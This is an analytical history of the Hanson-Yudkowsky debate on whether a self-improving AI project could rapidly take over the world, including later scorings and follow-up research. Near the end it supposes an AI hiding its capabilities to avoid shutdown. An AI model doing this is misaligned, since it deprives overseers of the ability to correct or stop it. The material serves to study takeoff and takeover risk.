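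Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion, which Yudkowsky defended, and 40 voted against it. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson wrote that he had "won" in the sense of gaining more votes, but both sides had lost votes, and his had lost fewer. He thought one could probably infer little about him from the result, because contrarians usually win such debates. He had "won" a similar one against the economist Bryan Caplan. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific and said that many more people were now undecided, and Hanson told the audience that they should be. Support for the motion fell only from 53% to 49% of the votes cast. The totals don't show who changed sides, so they are poor evidence about which arguments worked.

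A more useful revision came from an outsider, Kaj Sotala, who wrote about AI risk. According to the LessWrong Wiki's page on the debate, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, asked him in spring 2012 to summarize and analyze the arguments. Sotala had a draft ready that November. He sorted the material by topic and put claims next to their replies, so a reader could follow the dispute about sharing, for example, without searching through several posts and a transcript.

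Sotala also added a few notes of the kind a referee might write. He thought Yudkowsky's remarks about stars and cumulative search needed more rigour, since stars form gradually out of matter that earlier events have put in place. In another note he used Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to make Yudkowsky's point about self-sufficiency more exact. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on something it can make n times better, its overall performance improves by a factor of

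1 / [(1 − f) + f/n].

If a project makes 90% of its work a thousand times faster but still relies on outsiders for the other tenth, its overall speed rises less than tenfold. This supports Yudkowsky's view in one respect, because each further task the project takes over matters more than the last. It also supports Hanson's, because a project that still needs outside factories can't get far ahead of them.

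The summary introduced at least one error by presenting Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's probability of a sudden takeover as Yudkowsky's own estimate. Sotala recorded that the two had failed to agree and didn't name a winner.

The 2013 ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky collected the posts, the transcript and the summary. It doesn't mark its small updates to the text, and some are anachronisms. One post from December 2008 refers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which still had its old name at the time, and another refers to *Less Wrong*, which didn't exist yet. The last chapter is a technical report by Yudkowsky, about 150 pages long.

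### Hanson restates his case

Hanson posted his six-page last chapter, "Foom Debate, Again", on 18 February 2013 in answer to a comment Yudkowsky had made in June 2012. It can't be a reply to Yudkowsky's report, which came out ten weeks later. In the comment, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", where each side picks a favourite historical comparison and won't consider another, and wrote that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions.

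Hanson thought the arrival of humans, farming and industry gave a useful but weak starting estimate. He denied believing in one true analogy, or in any law that made such events alike. They were very rare, each had spread its gains more equally than the last, and they seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He again said he preferred vetted concepts, but allowed that a new problem may need some new ones.

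Hanson's one clear concession was that AIs able to redesign minds would be a new factor in the world, and that this could affect how well they improved themselves. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and there had been only three large, lasting increases in the growth rate. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom unless the study of growth gave some reason to single it out.

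This is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but it supports little more than that. Nobody has defined a "factor", so the count could be almost any number. Only one of the three events, the arrival of humans, involved a change in brains, and the two men disagreed about whether better brains or shared culture had caused it. Hanson was also still answering the fast version of Yudkowsky's claim, a takeover that might need only a weekend, more than four years after Yudkowsky had said that two years would suffice.

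### The 2013 report

In the nearly ninety-page *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) rebuilt his case around what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more mental work. He asked whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going. In his announcement, he called the report a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate.

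Yudkowsky added a detail about Fermi's reactor that he had left out in 2008. About 0.6% of the neutrons in such a reaction come late, from the further decay of fission products. With only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The corresponding distinction for an AI is between improvements it can make at once, such as rewriting its code or renting more servers, and those that have to wait for a new chip factory. In 2008 Yudkowsky had considered only whether k was above 1, but in the report he also considered how long each round of improvement takes.

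One of the three possible outcomes Yudkowsky described is the "intelligence fizzle", in which k is below 1. Suppose an amount of work w improves an AI only by log(w), and the AI then reinvests the gain. The results of successive rounds are log(w), log(w + log(w)) and so on. If w is 100 and the logarithms are natural, the first result is 4.61, the second is 4.65, and later rounds add almost nothing. Even millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve only a little more than one copy would.

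In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AIs speed up growth gradually because each does only a tiny part of the work. Yudkowsky roughly attributed this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. He also cited one of Hanson's 1998 papers for a forecast that the economy would double every one to twelve months, although Hanson had already corrected him on this in 2008.

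In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is well above 1 even for immediate improvements. The AI makes all the gains it can from software and existing computers. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from a laboratory by email and use them to build its own molecular factories.

The evidence comes from many fields, and it doesn't all point the same way:

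| Area | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | exponentially more computing power | steady, linear gains in playing strength |
| Computer chips | exponentially more research hours and money | computing power that grew faster still |
| Human evolution | no tenfold increase in time from one stage to the next | large gains in ability |
| Science | exponentially more papers | perhaps no more change in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970 |

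Yudkowsky argued that all of these cases are true at once, so nobody should choose one curve and declare that AI will follow it. He wanted a model of the underlying causes, which had to reproduce every curve on the list. For chess, such a model would relate playing strength to computing power and to the time engineers had spent on the algorithms.

One of Yudkowsky's chess examples contains a mistake that a referee might have caught. He wrote that Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 using 11.8 billion calculations per second, while a later program reached 3,202 using 2.4 billion. But 2.4 billion appears to be the clock speed of the later machine's Core 2 Quad processor. That chip has four cores, each of which can do several calculations per clock cycle, so the newer program had far more computing power than he stated. Chess software did improve, but by less than this comparison suggests.

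### Hanson's objections and the report

Hanson's complaint about homemade concepts had some effect. Yudkowsky now wrote that the problem looked more like economics than like physics or computer science, and he borrowed economists' language of returns and investment. He also used the Lucas critique, which warns that a pattern in past data may break down when its causes change. He stopped relying on a favourite comparison of his own. His examples of people who pick one analogy and treat it as obvious included Hanson's 2008 article on growth and three of his own posts from that year.

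Hanson had also objected that anyone can derive infinite growth by leaving out diminishing returns. The 2013 report fully considers that possibility in its fizzle scenario, but Yudkowsky still thought it fitted chips badly. He suggested that if improving chips became hard enough to prevent an explosion among researchers who ran on them, human engineers should have made slower than exponential progress, but they hadn't.

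That follows only if thinking time is all that goes into research, and by Yudkowsky's own account Intel had kept increasing its research hours and spending. Let S be the total research done so far, growing at a rate g, and let C be computing power, growing at a rate c. Then C is proportional to S^p, where p = c/g. If a fixed number of researchers run on the chips and think at a speed proportional to C, then

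dS/dt is proportional to S^p.

S goes to infinity at a finite date if p is greater than 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially if p is less than 1. Yudkowsky reported that computing power had grown faster than Intel's investment, which puts p above 1, and he credited Carl Shulman with the remark that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people. So his conclusion still holds despite the objection, but it depends on a measured value of p and on the assumption that factories and experiments can keep up with the researchers.

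Yudkowsky conceded part of the argument about whether chip designers need the latest chips. In a footnote to the 2013 report, he mentioned a chip with over two billion transistors and accepted that engineers now need computers to design one, much as a reader had argued in 2008. In another footnote, he allowed that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to keep progress on schedule, which would hide how hard the work was getting. He thought people at Intel could settle this, but he didn't know how to check it from public data.

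Yudkowsky also handled the evidence from brains more carefully. In December 2008 he had offered a version short enough for a T-shirt: humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, so imagine an AI with a thousand times more power. In the report he made a similar comparison but warned that the obvious conclusion about extra hardware was oversimplified and wrong. He called his summary of hominid evolution "incredibly oversimplified" and said scientists might single out *Homo erectus* as a stage because it is distant enough to have its own name, not because of its abilities.

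Yudkowsky deliberately set aside Hanson's argument that shared institutions would protect people. He proposed to study how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as possible, without asking what it would want or whether anyone could stop it. Otherwise, he wrote, one person says that an explosion doesn't matter because regulators will prevent it, another says that failed regulation doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible, and nobody finishes discussing either claim. This is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but it means that a high return on reinvestment would not by itself show that people were in danger.

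Yudkowsky thought each side should next write down its curves for returns on investment and state which possibilities it believed history had already ruled out. This would have given critics something definite to check. He hoped economists would take up the work. In *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), MIRI directed the public to an open discussion and invited technical readers to apply for a private mailing list.

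Such curves would not necessarily settle Hanson's main objection, which was about locality. The report has a subsection of about six pages on local and distributed explosions, but Yudkowsky framed the main question to cover a single AI, a well-coordinated group or a whole population of AIs. If k were far above 1 for the AI industry as a whole, while each company kept learning from the others, there would be an intelligence explosion and Hanson would still be right that no single project would take over.

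## How later readers scored the predictions

Soon after the ebook came out, Olle Häggström (2013) wrote in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* that he didn't know who was right but found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book. He thought Hanson mainly extended past trends, while Yudkowsky worked out how things operate and combined the results to predict something new. As a statistician, Häggström wasn't persuaded by Hanson's forecast from growth modes, because it used too few cases and gave too little reason for the pattern to continue.

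Häggström had doubts about Yudkowsky too. The dialogue in which a Skeptic underrates the first humans reminded him of pseudoscientists who point out that people also laughed at Galileo. He also wasn't sure Yudkowsky had dealt with the example of Engelbart. If writing is 2% of the work of research and the thinking an AI could do is 90%, the rest of the work, such as logistics, would eventually hold progress back in both cases. Häggström asked whether the two cases differed in kind or only in degree. An AI might improve the logistics too, but he wasn't sure this settled the matter.

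The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it ever came, would come gradually and in many places. But he doubted that it would come at all, and was surprised that Hanson had so readily granted that it was plausible. He noted that people with high IQs don't get any smarter, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. A reader named Carl replied that people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas programmers already rewrite software. He added that a process can far surpass its nearest biological competitor before it levels off, as spacecraft and nuclear weapons did. Carl's reply answers the point about IQ well but leaves open how far an AI would get before it levelled off.

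### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky thought this supported his side of the debate. He understood Hanson to have argued that accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains in AI, but the program played better than humans without using the knowledge of Go they had built up over centuries. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023), the most detailed scoring of the debate, quotes his remarks.

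Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He wrote that anyone relying on it should record the assumption behind it, that an AI can't quickly absorb what people know about the wider world, and then watch whether it held. Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

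Hanson's reply was reasonable. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and can always determine who won, and few other subjects offer anything like that. The Go result showed that a good learning method can replace human knowledge when practice is almost unlimited and the score is certain, but not how often those conditions hold.

1a3orn therefore looked at later AI systems. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. 1a3orn mistakenly put OpenAI's Dota 2 program in the same group. That program learned by playing against itself, although its engineers scripted some decisions and designed detailed rewards. Language models counted for more, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. The report on Google's PaLM 2 lists 18 people for the model's data, more than for its architecture. 1a3orn thought Hanson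 would get a little credit if language models turned out to be a better guide to general AI than AlphaGo Zero, but left open whether they would.

Language models have since clearly become the better guide, but they have also moved beyond imitation. A commenter on the 2023 scoring had said that such systems relied heavily on imitating experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Hanson can say that general AI needed a huge amount of human content to get started, though a system trained on it can then solve problems it has never seen, as Yudkowsky can point out.

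### Who would have been more surprised

Yudkowsky claimed in a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, that later events had fit his side of the foom debate better than Hanson's. He argued in a discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo that the language model GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had predicted, whereas Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training for many subjects. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it.

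1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find that argument. The scoring was partly an attempt to rely on what the two men had written instead of on such memories. To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the ebook, chose predictions on which there was now strong evidence, and mostly kept those that came up more than once. 1a3orn then asked who would have been more surprised by events, someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky.

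The rule compares how likely the outcome was if Hanson's view was right with how likely it was if Yudkowsky's was. But neither man had given these probabilities, so the scorer had to guess them from what the two had written. 1a3orn worded each prediction so that Yudkowsky would agree with it and Hanson wouldn't.

| Prediction | 1a3orn's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Modern systems far surpass Cyc and don't need its knowledge |
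| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI is well on its way, while emulations look as distant as in 2008 |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Designs converged, and developers reuse trained networks |
| Improvements in one project won't help others much | Hanson | A better basic design would help with speech, text and images |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress after 2012 relied on huge growth in computing power |
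| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero and language models point in different directions |
| Simple architectures will generalize widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky may never have predicted this |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, but would have accepted any verdict from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn also thought the result supported Hanson's preference for vetted abstractions. Hanson had used economics to predict that designs would converge and that projects would benefit from each other's work, while Yudkowsky had used his own reading of human evolution to argue that computing power mattered little.

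The score of three to two looks more exact than it is. Two of Hanson's three wins have the same cause, which is that both trained networks and improvements spread more easily once most developers use the same design. Hanson's mistake about Cyc counts against him as a judge of AI research, though not against economics. The list could include only claims that someone could check before superintelligence existed, so it leaves out foom itself.

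Few readers contested the verdict on Cyc. Hanson had already conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Zack_M_Davis quoted a more specific forecast from Hanson, that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writings. Language models plainly refuted this forecast, which is easier to score than most of the debate because it gives the order of two events.

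The claim about simple architectures should now look better for Yudkowsky, at least in the form he put in writing. In 2008 he doubted that anyone could build an AI that could replace people in one demanding job but couldn't learn many others. 1a3orn set this aside because the AIs of 2023 couldn't plan over long periods. Since then developers have turned general language models into agents that write software, search the web and carry out tasks with many steps. One general system now does many kinds of work, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described than to a collection of specialized tools.

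### How one prediction got two opposite scores

1a3orn's verdict on sharing drew the strongest objections. It called Hanson the clear winner because almost everyone now used neural networks, mostly Transformers. Developers could adapt a language model to handle images, or merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned.

One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* had expected this point to go to Yudkowsky rather than Hanson. The commenter wrote that averaging models' weights seemed to work only for image generators, and that two language models seemed almost unable to exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output. A second commenter also gave the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrained their systems and reused almost nothing. A third, cfoster0, replied that averaging works for language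 models too if they start from the same initial weights and share the early part of their training. The first commenter thought this condition ruled out most pairs of language models.

A common starting point matters when networks are averaged. Suppose two networks each have one unit that responds to wheels and one that responds to windows, but in the opposite order. Both work equally well, but if an engineer averages them position by position, each new unit mixes wheels with windows, and the result may be useless. Networks with a common ancestor usually keep the same order, so averaging them still makes sense. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that two AIs with the same architecture could form their own concepts of an apple and end up thinking in different languages. That describes the problem fairly well for networks trained separately.

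Who was right depends on what "trading cognitive content" means. Yudkowsky was mostly right if it means moving knowledge directly between the internals of separately trained AIs, but Hanson was right if it means one project using what another project's AI has learned. By 2023 hobbyists were using text from GPT-4 to teach its behaviour to versions of LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta. Hanson's meaning matters more for locality, because a rival can catch up by training on an AI's answers even if it can't copy the AI's internal knowledge.

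A forecast written in 2008 could have separated these meanings:

> By the end of 2023, engineers will transfer a skill from one widely used AI system, A, to another, B, that lacks it. Different organisations must have trained the two systems from separate starting points. The transfer must close at least 80% of the gap between their scores on a test of that skill, and use no more than a tenth of the computing power needed to teach B the skill without A.

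The first version of the question would have let the engineers use only A's internal workings, and the second would also have let them use A's answers. Each man would have given a probability for each version. Suppose Hanson had given the second version 80% and Yudkowsky had given it 20%. A success would have favoured Hanson by four to one, and a failure would have favoured Yudkowsky by the same ratio. The results would have settled who had won on each version, though readers could still have argued about which version mattered more.

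Retraining could also slow a takeoff. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that a leading system takes about three months to train. If each major improvement required such a training run, a takeoff within weeks would be hard, although Forethought notes that some improvements don't require retraining.

The verdict on whether improvements spread has a similar weakness. 1a3orn counted improvements that human researchers make and publish. Yudkowsky was mostly describing changes that an AI makes to its own code, and he expected such an AI to keep them to itself. Evidence about human researchers shows that the improvements would be useful to others, but not that a leading project would share them.

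### Computing power

Yudkowsky made unusually specific claims about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person could probably run on an ordinary desktop from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. Hanson wrote less on the subject, but by 2011 he was saying that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

1a3orn thought that prediction described the next decade almost exactly. Modern AI is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. In 1a3orn's view, AlexNet's most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, rather than a new algorithm, because the code made it possible to train a much larger network in a week. By 2023, even a frugal AI startup needed to buy a machine that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

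In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, readers tried to measure the contributions of better algorithms and cheaper chips to AI progress. One replied that algorithms had recently contributed more. Another gave figures for 2012 to 2020, when researchers found ways to match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation, while the price of computation fell by a smaller factor. But developers also spent far more money, so the computing power used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

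If these gains multiply, the total is at least 440,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra computing power accounts for about 70% of it:

log(10,000) / log(440,000) = 4 / 5.64 ≈ 0.71.

This is only a rough guide, because the 44-fold figure comes from one image task, and another commenter objected to treating it as a general improvement in software. Still, if algorithms had mattered far more than hardware, as Yudkowsky thought, their share should have been much larger than 30%.

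Yudkowsky later told Ngo that researchers had needed so much computing power because of their own limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. That could be true, since nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop couldn't run a human-level mind if someone knew how to program it. But Yudkowsky had forecast what would happen, not only what was possible. 1a3orn suspected that Yudkowsky had partly changed his mind, because he now wanted an international ban on huge computing clusters, which would make little sense if AI progress depended almost entirely on algorithms.

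The evidence has favoured Hanson on the cost of reaching the frontier. The largest technology companies each spend at least tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Yudkowsky has a better case on what it takes to match the frontier later. One commenter on the 2023 scoring thought that new language models were starting to match older ones ten times their size, with a tenth of the computing power for training, and suggested counting this as a win for Yudkowsky. If the commenter is right about the models, reaching a new level of ability takes vast resources the first time but far fewer soon after, which helps followers catch up.

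### Whether one project has pulled ahead

Christiano gave the most careful split verdict in the 2022 comments on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on how soon AI would become important and how general its methods would be. Hanson had once expected human-level AI to take about 300 years, partly because he asked experts how far their own fields had come. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had put progress in reasoning by analogy at 5% in 20 years. Christiano gave a then-current OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used, and it got only one wrong.

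However, Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked bad on the main question, which was whether a small group, perhaps nine people, could build an AI that overtook the world. AI projects had since become billion-dollar businesses that sold their products.

A commenter named habryka disagreed about small groups, saying that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3, and that small software teams often beat large ones. Ten months later, Zack_M_Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. habryka accepted this as counterevidence, a concession few others in the dispute made so openly. He added that he had moved away from his earlier view over the past year, though he still expected small teams to be less than a year behind.

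A project's lead over its rivals is a better test of locality than its size, though. If a company with 10,000 employees left everyone else behind, the takeoff would still be local. Christiano wrote in the same comments that many laboratories had roughly equally good methods and that none had pulled far ahead. He thought most of the differences between them came from how much each firm was willing to bet.

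Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. A company could keep a stronger one to itself, so its lead could be larger than public comparisons show.

Hanson's view fits these facts better, but how much they count against Yudkowsky depends on how long a takeoff his claim allows. If the takeoff lasted weeks, a lead of a few months would be more than enough, and nothing before it would have to look unusual. Yudkowsky said that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument, which made his claim easier to defend in 2008. But two years would give followers only a few months behind plenty of time to copy the leader, so that version of his claim is easier to criticize now.

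In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, Christiano complained that people who expect a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky in particular, didn't accept the steady run of ordinary progress as evidence against them. He admitted that such evidence can only accumulate on one side, and gave an example. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any time between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time t, Alice expected that with certainty, but Bob gave it a probability of only 1 − t. The evidence therefore favours Alice by

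1 / (1 − t),

which is two to one at the halfway point and ten to one at t = 0.9. If the world ended at any time before 1, however, Alice would be completely wrong.

The example shows why years without a foom should gradually lower a reader's confidence that one will happen, but can't settle the question. It is harder to say how much that confidence should fall. Bob named an interval, but Yudkowsky gave no date in 2008, so nobody knows the current value of t.

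### What counts as a track record

Some readers thought scoring the predictions was a mistake. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had claimed a good record as a forecaster without making forecasts that anyone could score. Daniel Kokotajlo thought this was unfair, since Yudkowsky had never literally made that claim, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo at first agreed that Yudkowsky had come off better than Hanson, but after reading Christiano's list he accepted that Hanson had won several points and that the result depended on how much weight each point got.

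Yudkowsky replied in the same comments with a prediction he considered successful. In April 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for a weak form of general AI about five years closer. He had mockingly asked whether they should also forecast what their forecast would be in three years. A month later the date moved again by about as much, and he said he had implicitly predicted this. Eli Tyre answered that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that a five-year shift at some point in three years was likely anyway.

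In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel asked more broadly how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's estimates just because they are his. He listed several of Yudkowsky's confident predictions, from an early belief that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone to later views on AI, and argued that Yudkowsky tended to be dramatic and overconfident. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was among the few best thinkers on a very hard subject, and that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker isn't necessarily good at assigning probabilities.

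After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have explained how he picked his examples, which were the ones that came to mind first. He also narrowed his claim about takeoff to say only that nobody in the early or middle 2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident it would be fast, because supporters of that view hadn't yet answered many possible objections. Asking whether the arguments justified that confidence is a better standard than asking who turned out to be right, because a reader can apply it without waiting for the outcome and it is close to what a referee would have asked at the time.

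The two men's recent estimates are hard to compare. 1a3orn reported that Hanson put the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky above 99%. Commenters objected that the two mean different things by doom. One recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another said Hanson expects machines to replace humanity eventually and doesn't consider this a disaster, while Yudkowsky would.

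A later review of the scoring, posted on the same site and reproduced with *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, drew a harsher conclusion. The reviewer distinguished forecasters, who predict events, from astrologers, who write things that later readers will take for correct predictions. The reviewer wrote that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still seriously disagree about how it turned out after its time has passed.

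That is a fair description of the argument about sharing, but not of the whole debate. Hanson's forecast about Cyc and ordinary writing was specific enough to be proved wrong, and so was Yudkowsky's expectation that computing power would matter little. Both men made their clearest mistakes in their most definite claims, so under a scoring system that ignored vague claims, they would have scored better by being vaguer.

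Even willing opponents find it hard to write better forecasts. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a long time looking for bets and, by May 2022, had settled on one, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise, and one result that weak can't settle whose view of AI development is right.

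## How later research used the exchange and tested its assumptions

Later authors who mention the debate mostly cite it as a record of what Hanson and Yudkowsky believed or as a piece of history. It would make poor evidence for a claim about AI, because neither man measured much. Several authors who work on the same questions don't mention it at all.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, cites the ebook once, in an appendix on critics of fast takeoff. After naming several papers on the limits of self-improvement, Luuk adds that these disagreements also exist "in debate form". To state the opposing view exactly, Luuk quotes a chapter from a 2008 academic book, in which Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement, once past a critical point, reaches superintelligence within weeks. Luuk counts any takeoff that lasts months or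 years as slow. Yudkowsky said that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument, but he said so only on the blog. Luuk is therefore criticizing a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky had relied on since 2008.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) has a section on whether human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. The section cites Yudkowsky but not Hanson or the ebook. Its arguments against an explosion, including diminishing returns and the difficulty of measuring intelligence, come from a 2016 article by Toby Walsh.

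Three recent studies examine quantities that the debate left unmeasured, but none of them cites it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites Yudkowsky only for the term "recursive self-improvement", from a 2001 work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) takes a definition from Yudkowsky's 2013 report. The debate's ideas may still have reached these researchers through other books and essays, two of which did much to reshape the argument.

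### Speed and locality in *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used ideas from both sides in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book opens with growth modes, Hanson's subject, and follows Yudkowsky in treating the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as small on the scale of possible minds. Bostrom also gave consecutive chapters to two questions that had been mixed together in 2008: how fast an AI would rise past the human level, and whether the leading project would gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

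For speed, he used a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. An AI that works on itself adds to O, as Yudkowsky expected, while diminishing returns raise R, as Hanson expected. But Bostrom had no measurements to show which would grow faster. One of his example curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to one of his critics, points out that Bostrom called his equations "intended for illustration only" and expected recalcitrance to rise near the physical limits of computing.

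Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, broke Bostrom's case into numbered steps and said that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mostly about the most controversial one. Readers took up the argument again in the comments. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn a great deal once it had access to the internet. One reader asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet already, on its way to the human level. Language models developed in roughly that way, so this source of a sudden jump has largely gone.

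Another commenter raised an objection similar to Hanson's about locality. Many projects attract more effort as they succeed, the commenter said, but that is very far from one project growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own improvements. The commenter thought Bostrom's argument was too qualitative to show that anything so unusual would happen. Hanson wasn't persuaded by Bostrom's book either. The LessWrong Wiki's page on the debate lists his response, a 2014 post called "I Still Don't Get Foom".

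### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a new argument for gradual takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Before an AI that transforms the world, there should be one that transforms it a little less. The argument assumes that developers compete to make AI useful and so leave few easy improvements unused. It doesn't depend on emulations or on two past jumps in economic growth, which were the weakest parts of Hanson's forecast.

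Christiano also turned the position into a claim that people could eventually check. He expected a complete four-year period in which world output doubles, with growth averaging about 19% a year, before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Scott Alexander (2022) reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that output was then doubling about every 25 years, and that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

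Hanson's scenario could count as fast by Christiano's test. In 2008 Hanson expected output to be doubling every year about three years after growth first looked unusual, which leaves hardly any time for a full four-year doubling beforehand. But the test measures speed, and Hanson had mainly denied that one project would leave the others behind.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was still the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make complex tools, so simple changes that would have improved it could have been available for a long time without evolution making them. AI companies look for useful abilities on purpose, so he expected them to find such changes early. This argument weakens the analogy more than anything Hanson said about it in 2008, because it explains how the human case could be abrupt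 and AI development still gradual. Yudkowsky granted that deliberate work on general ability should change the curve of AI progress somewhat, but he didn't think this showed that it would be smooth.

Christiano expected AIs that are only moderately good at improving themselves to arrive before any that excel at it. Yudkowsky answered with his analogy to a nuclear reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly equal but lead to very different results.

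The arithmetic gives each of them some support. If every improvement leads to k more, and k is below 1, then one initial improvement produces 1/(1 − k) in total:

- 10 if k is 0.9
- 100 if k is 0.99
- 1,000 if k is 0.999

As Yudkowsky said, the gains have no limit if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average. But an AI just below that threshold would already be producing large gains, which people would probably notice. With an average of 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes about 693 rounds to double. That is 58 years if a round lasts a month, or less than 12 hours if it lasts a minute. Crossing the threshold is therefore sudden only if the rounds are short, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky said how long they would be.

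Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give much warning. Regulators could delay useful products, and an AI that expected people to shut it down might hide what it could do. In either case, output might look ordinary until very late, even if the AI had improved smoothly.

### The debate as history

Alexander had followed the 2008 debate as a reader of the blog. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that the debate had an "iconic status" among transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits with technology. He thought Hanson's side mattered less by then because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, and he said Christiano had inherited "the gradualist torch".

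Alexander's summary of Hanson is misleading. He contrasted Yudkowsky's lightning-fast takeoff with a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions build on each other over decades. He left out Hanson's forecast that the economy might double every week to month, and he hardly mentioned locality. Hanson would have predicted an economy that doubled every month, but someone who knew the debate only from this essay would think it proved him wrong. The open question would be whether one project was responsible for the speed.

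A year later, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander wrote that a "gradual" takeoff offers little comfort. The researcher Tom Davidson had modelled AI progress as depending mainly on computing power. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

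### The growth rule

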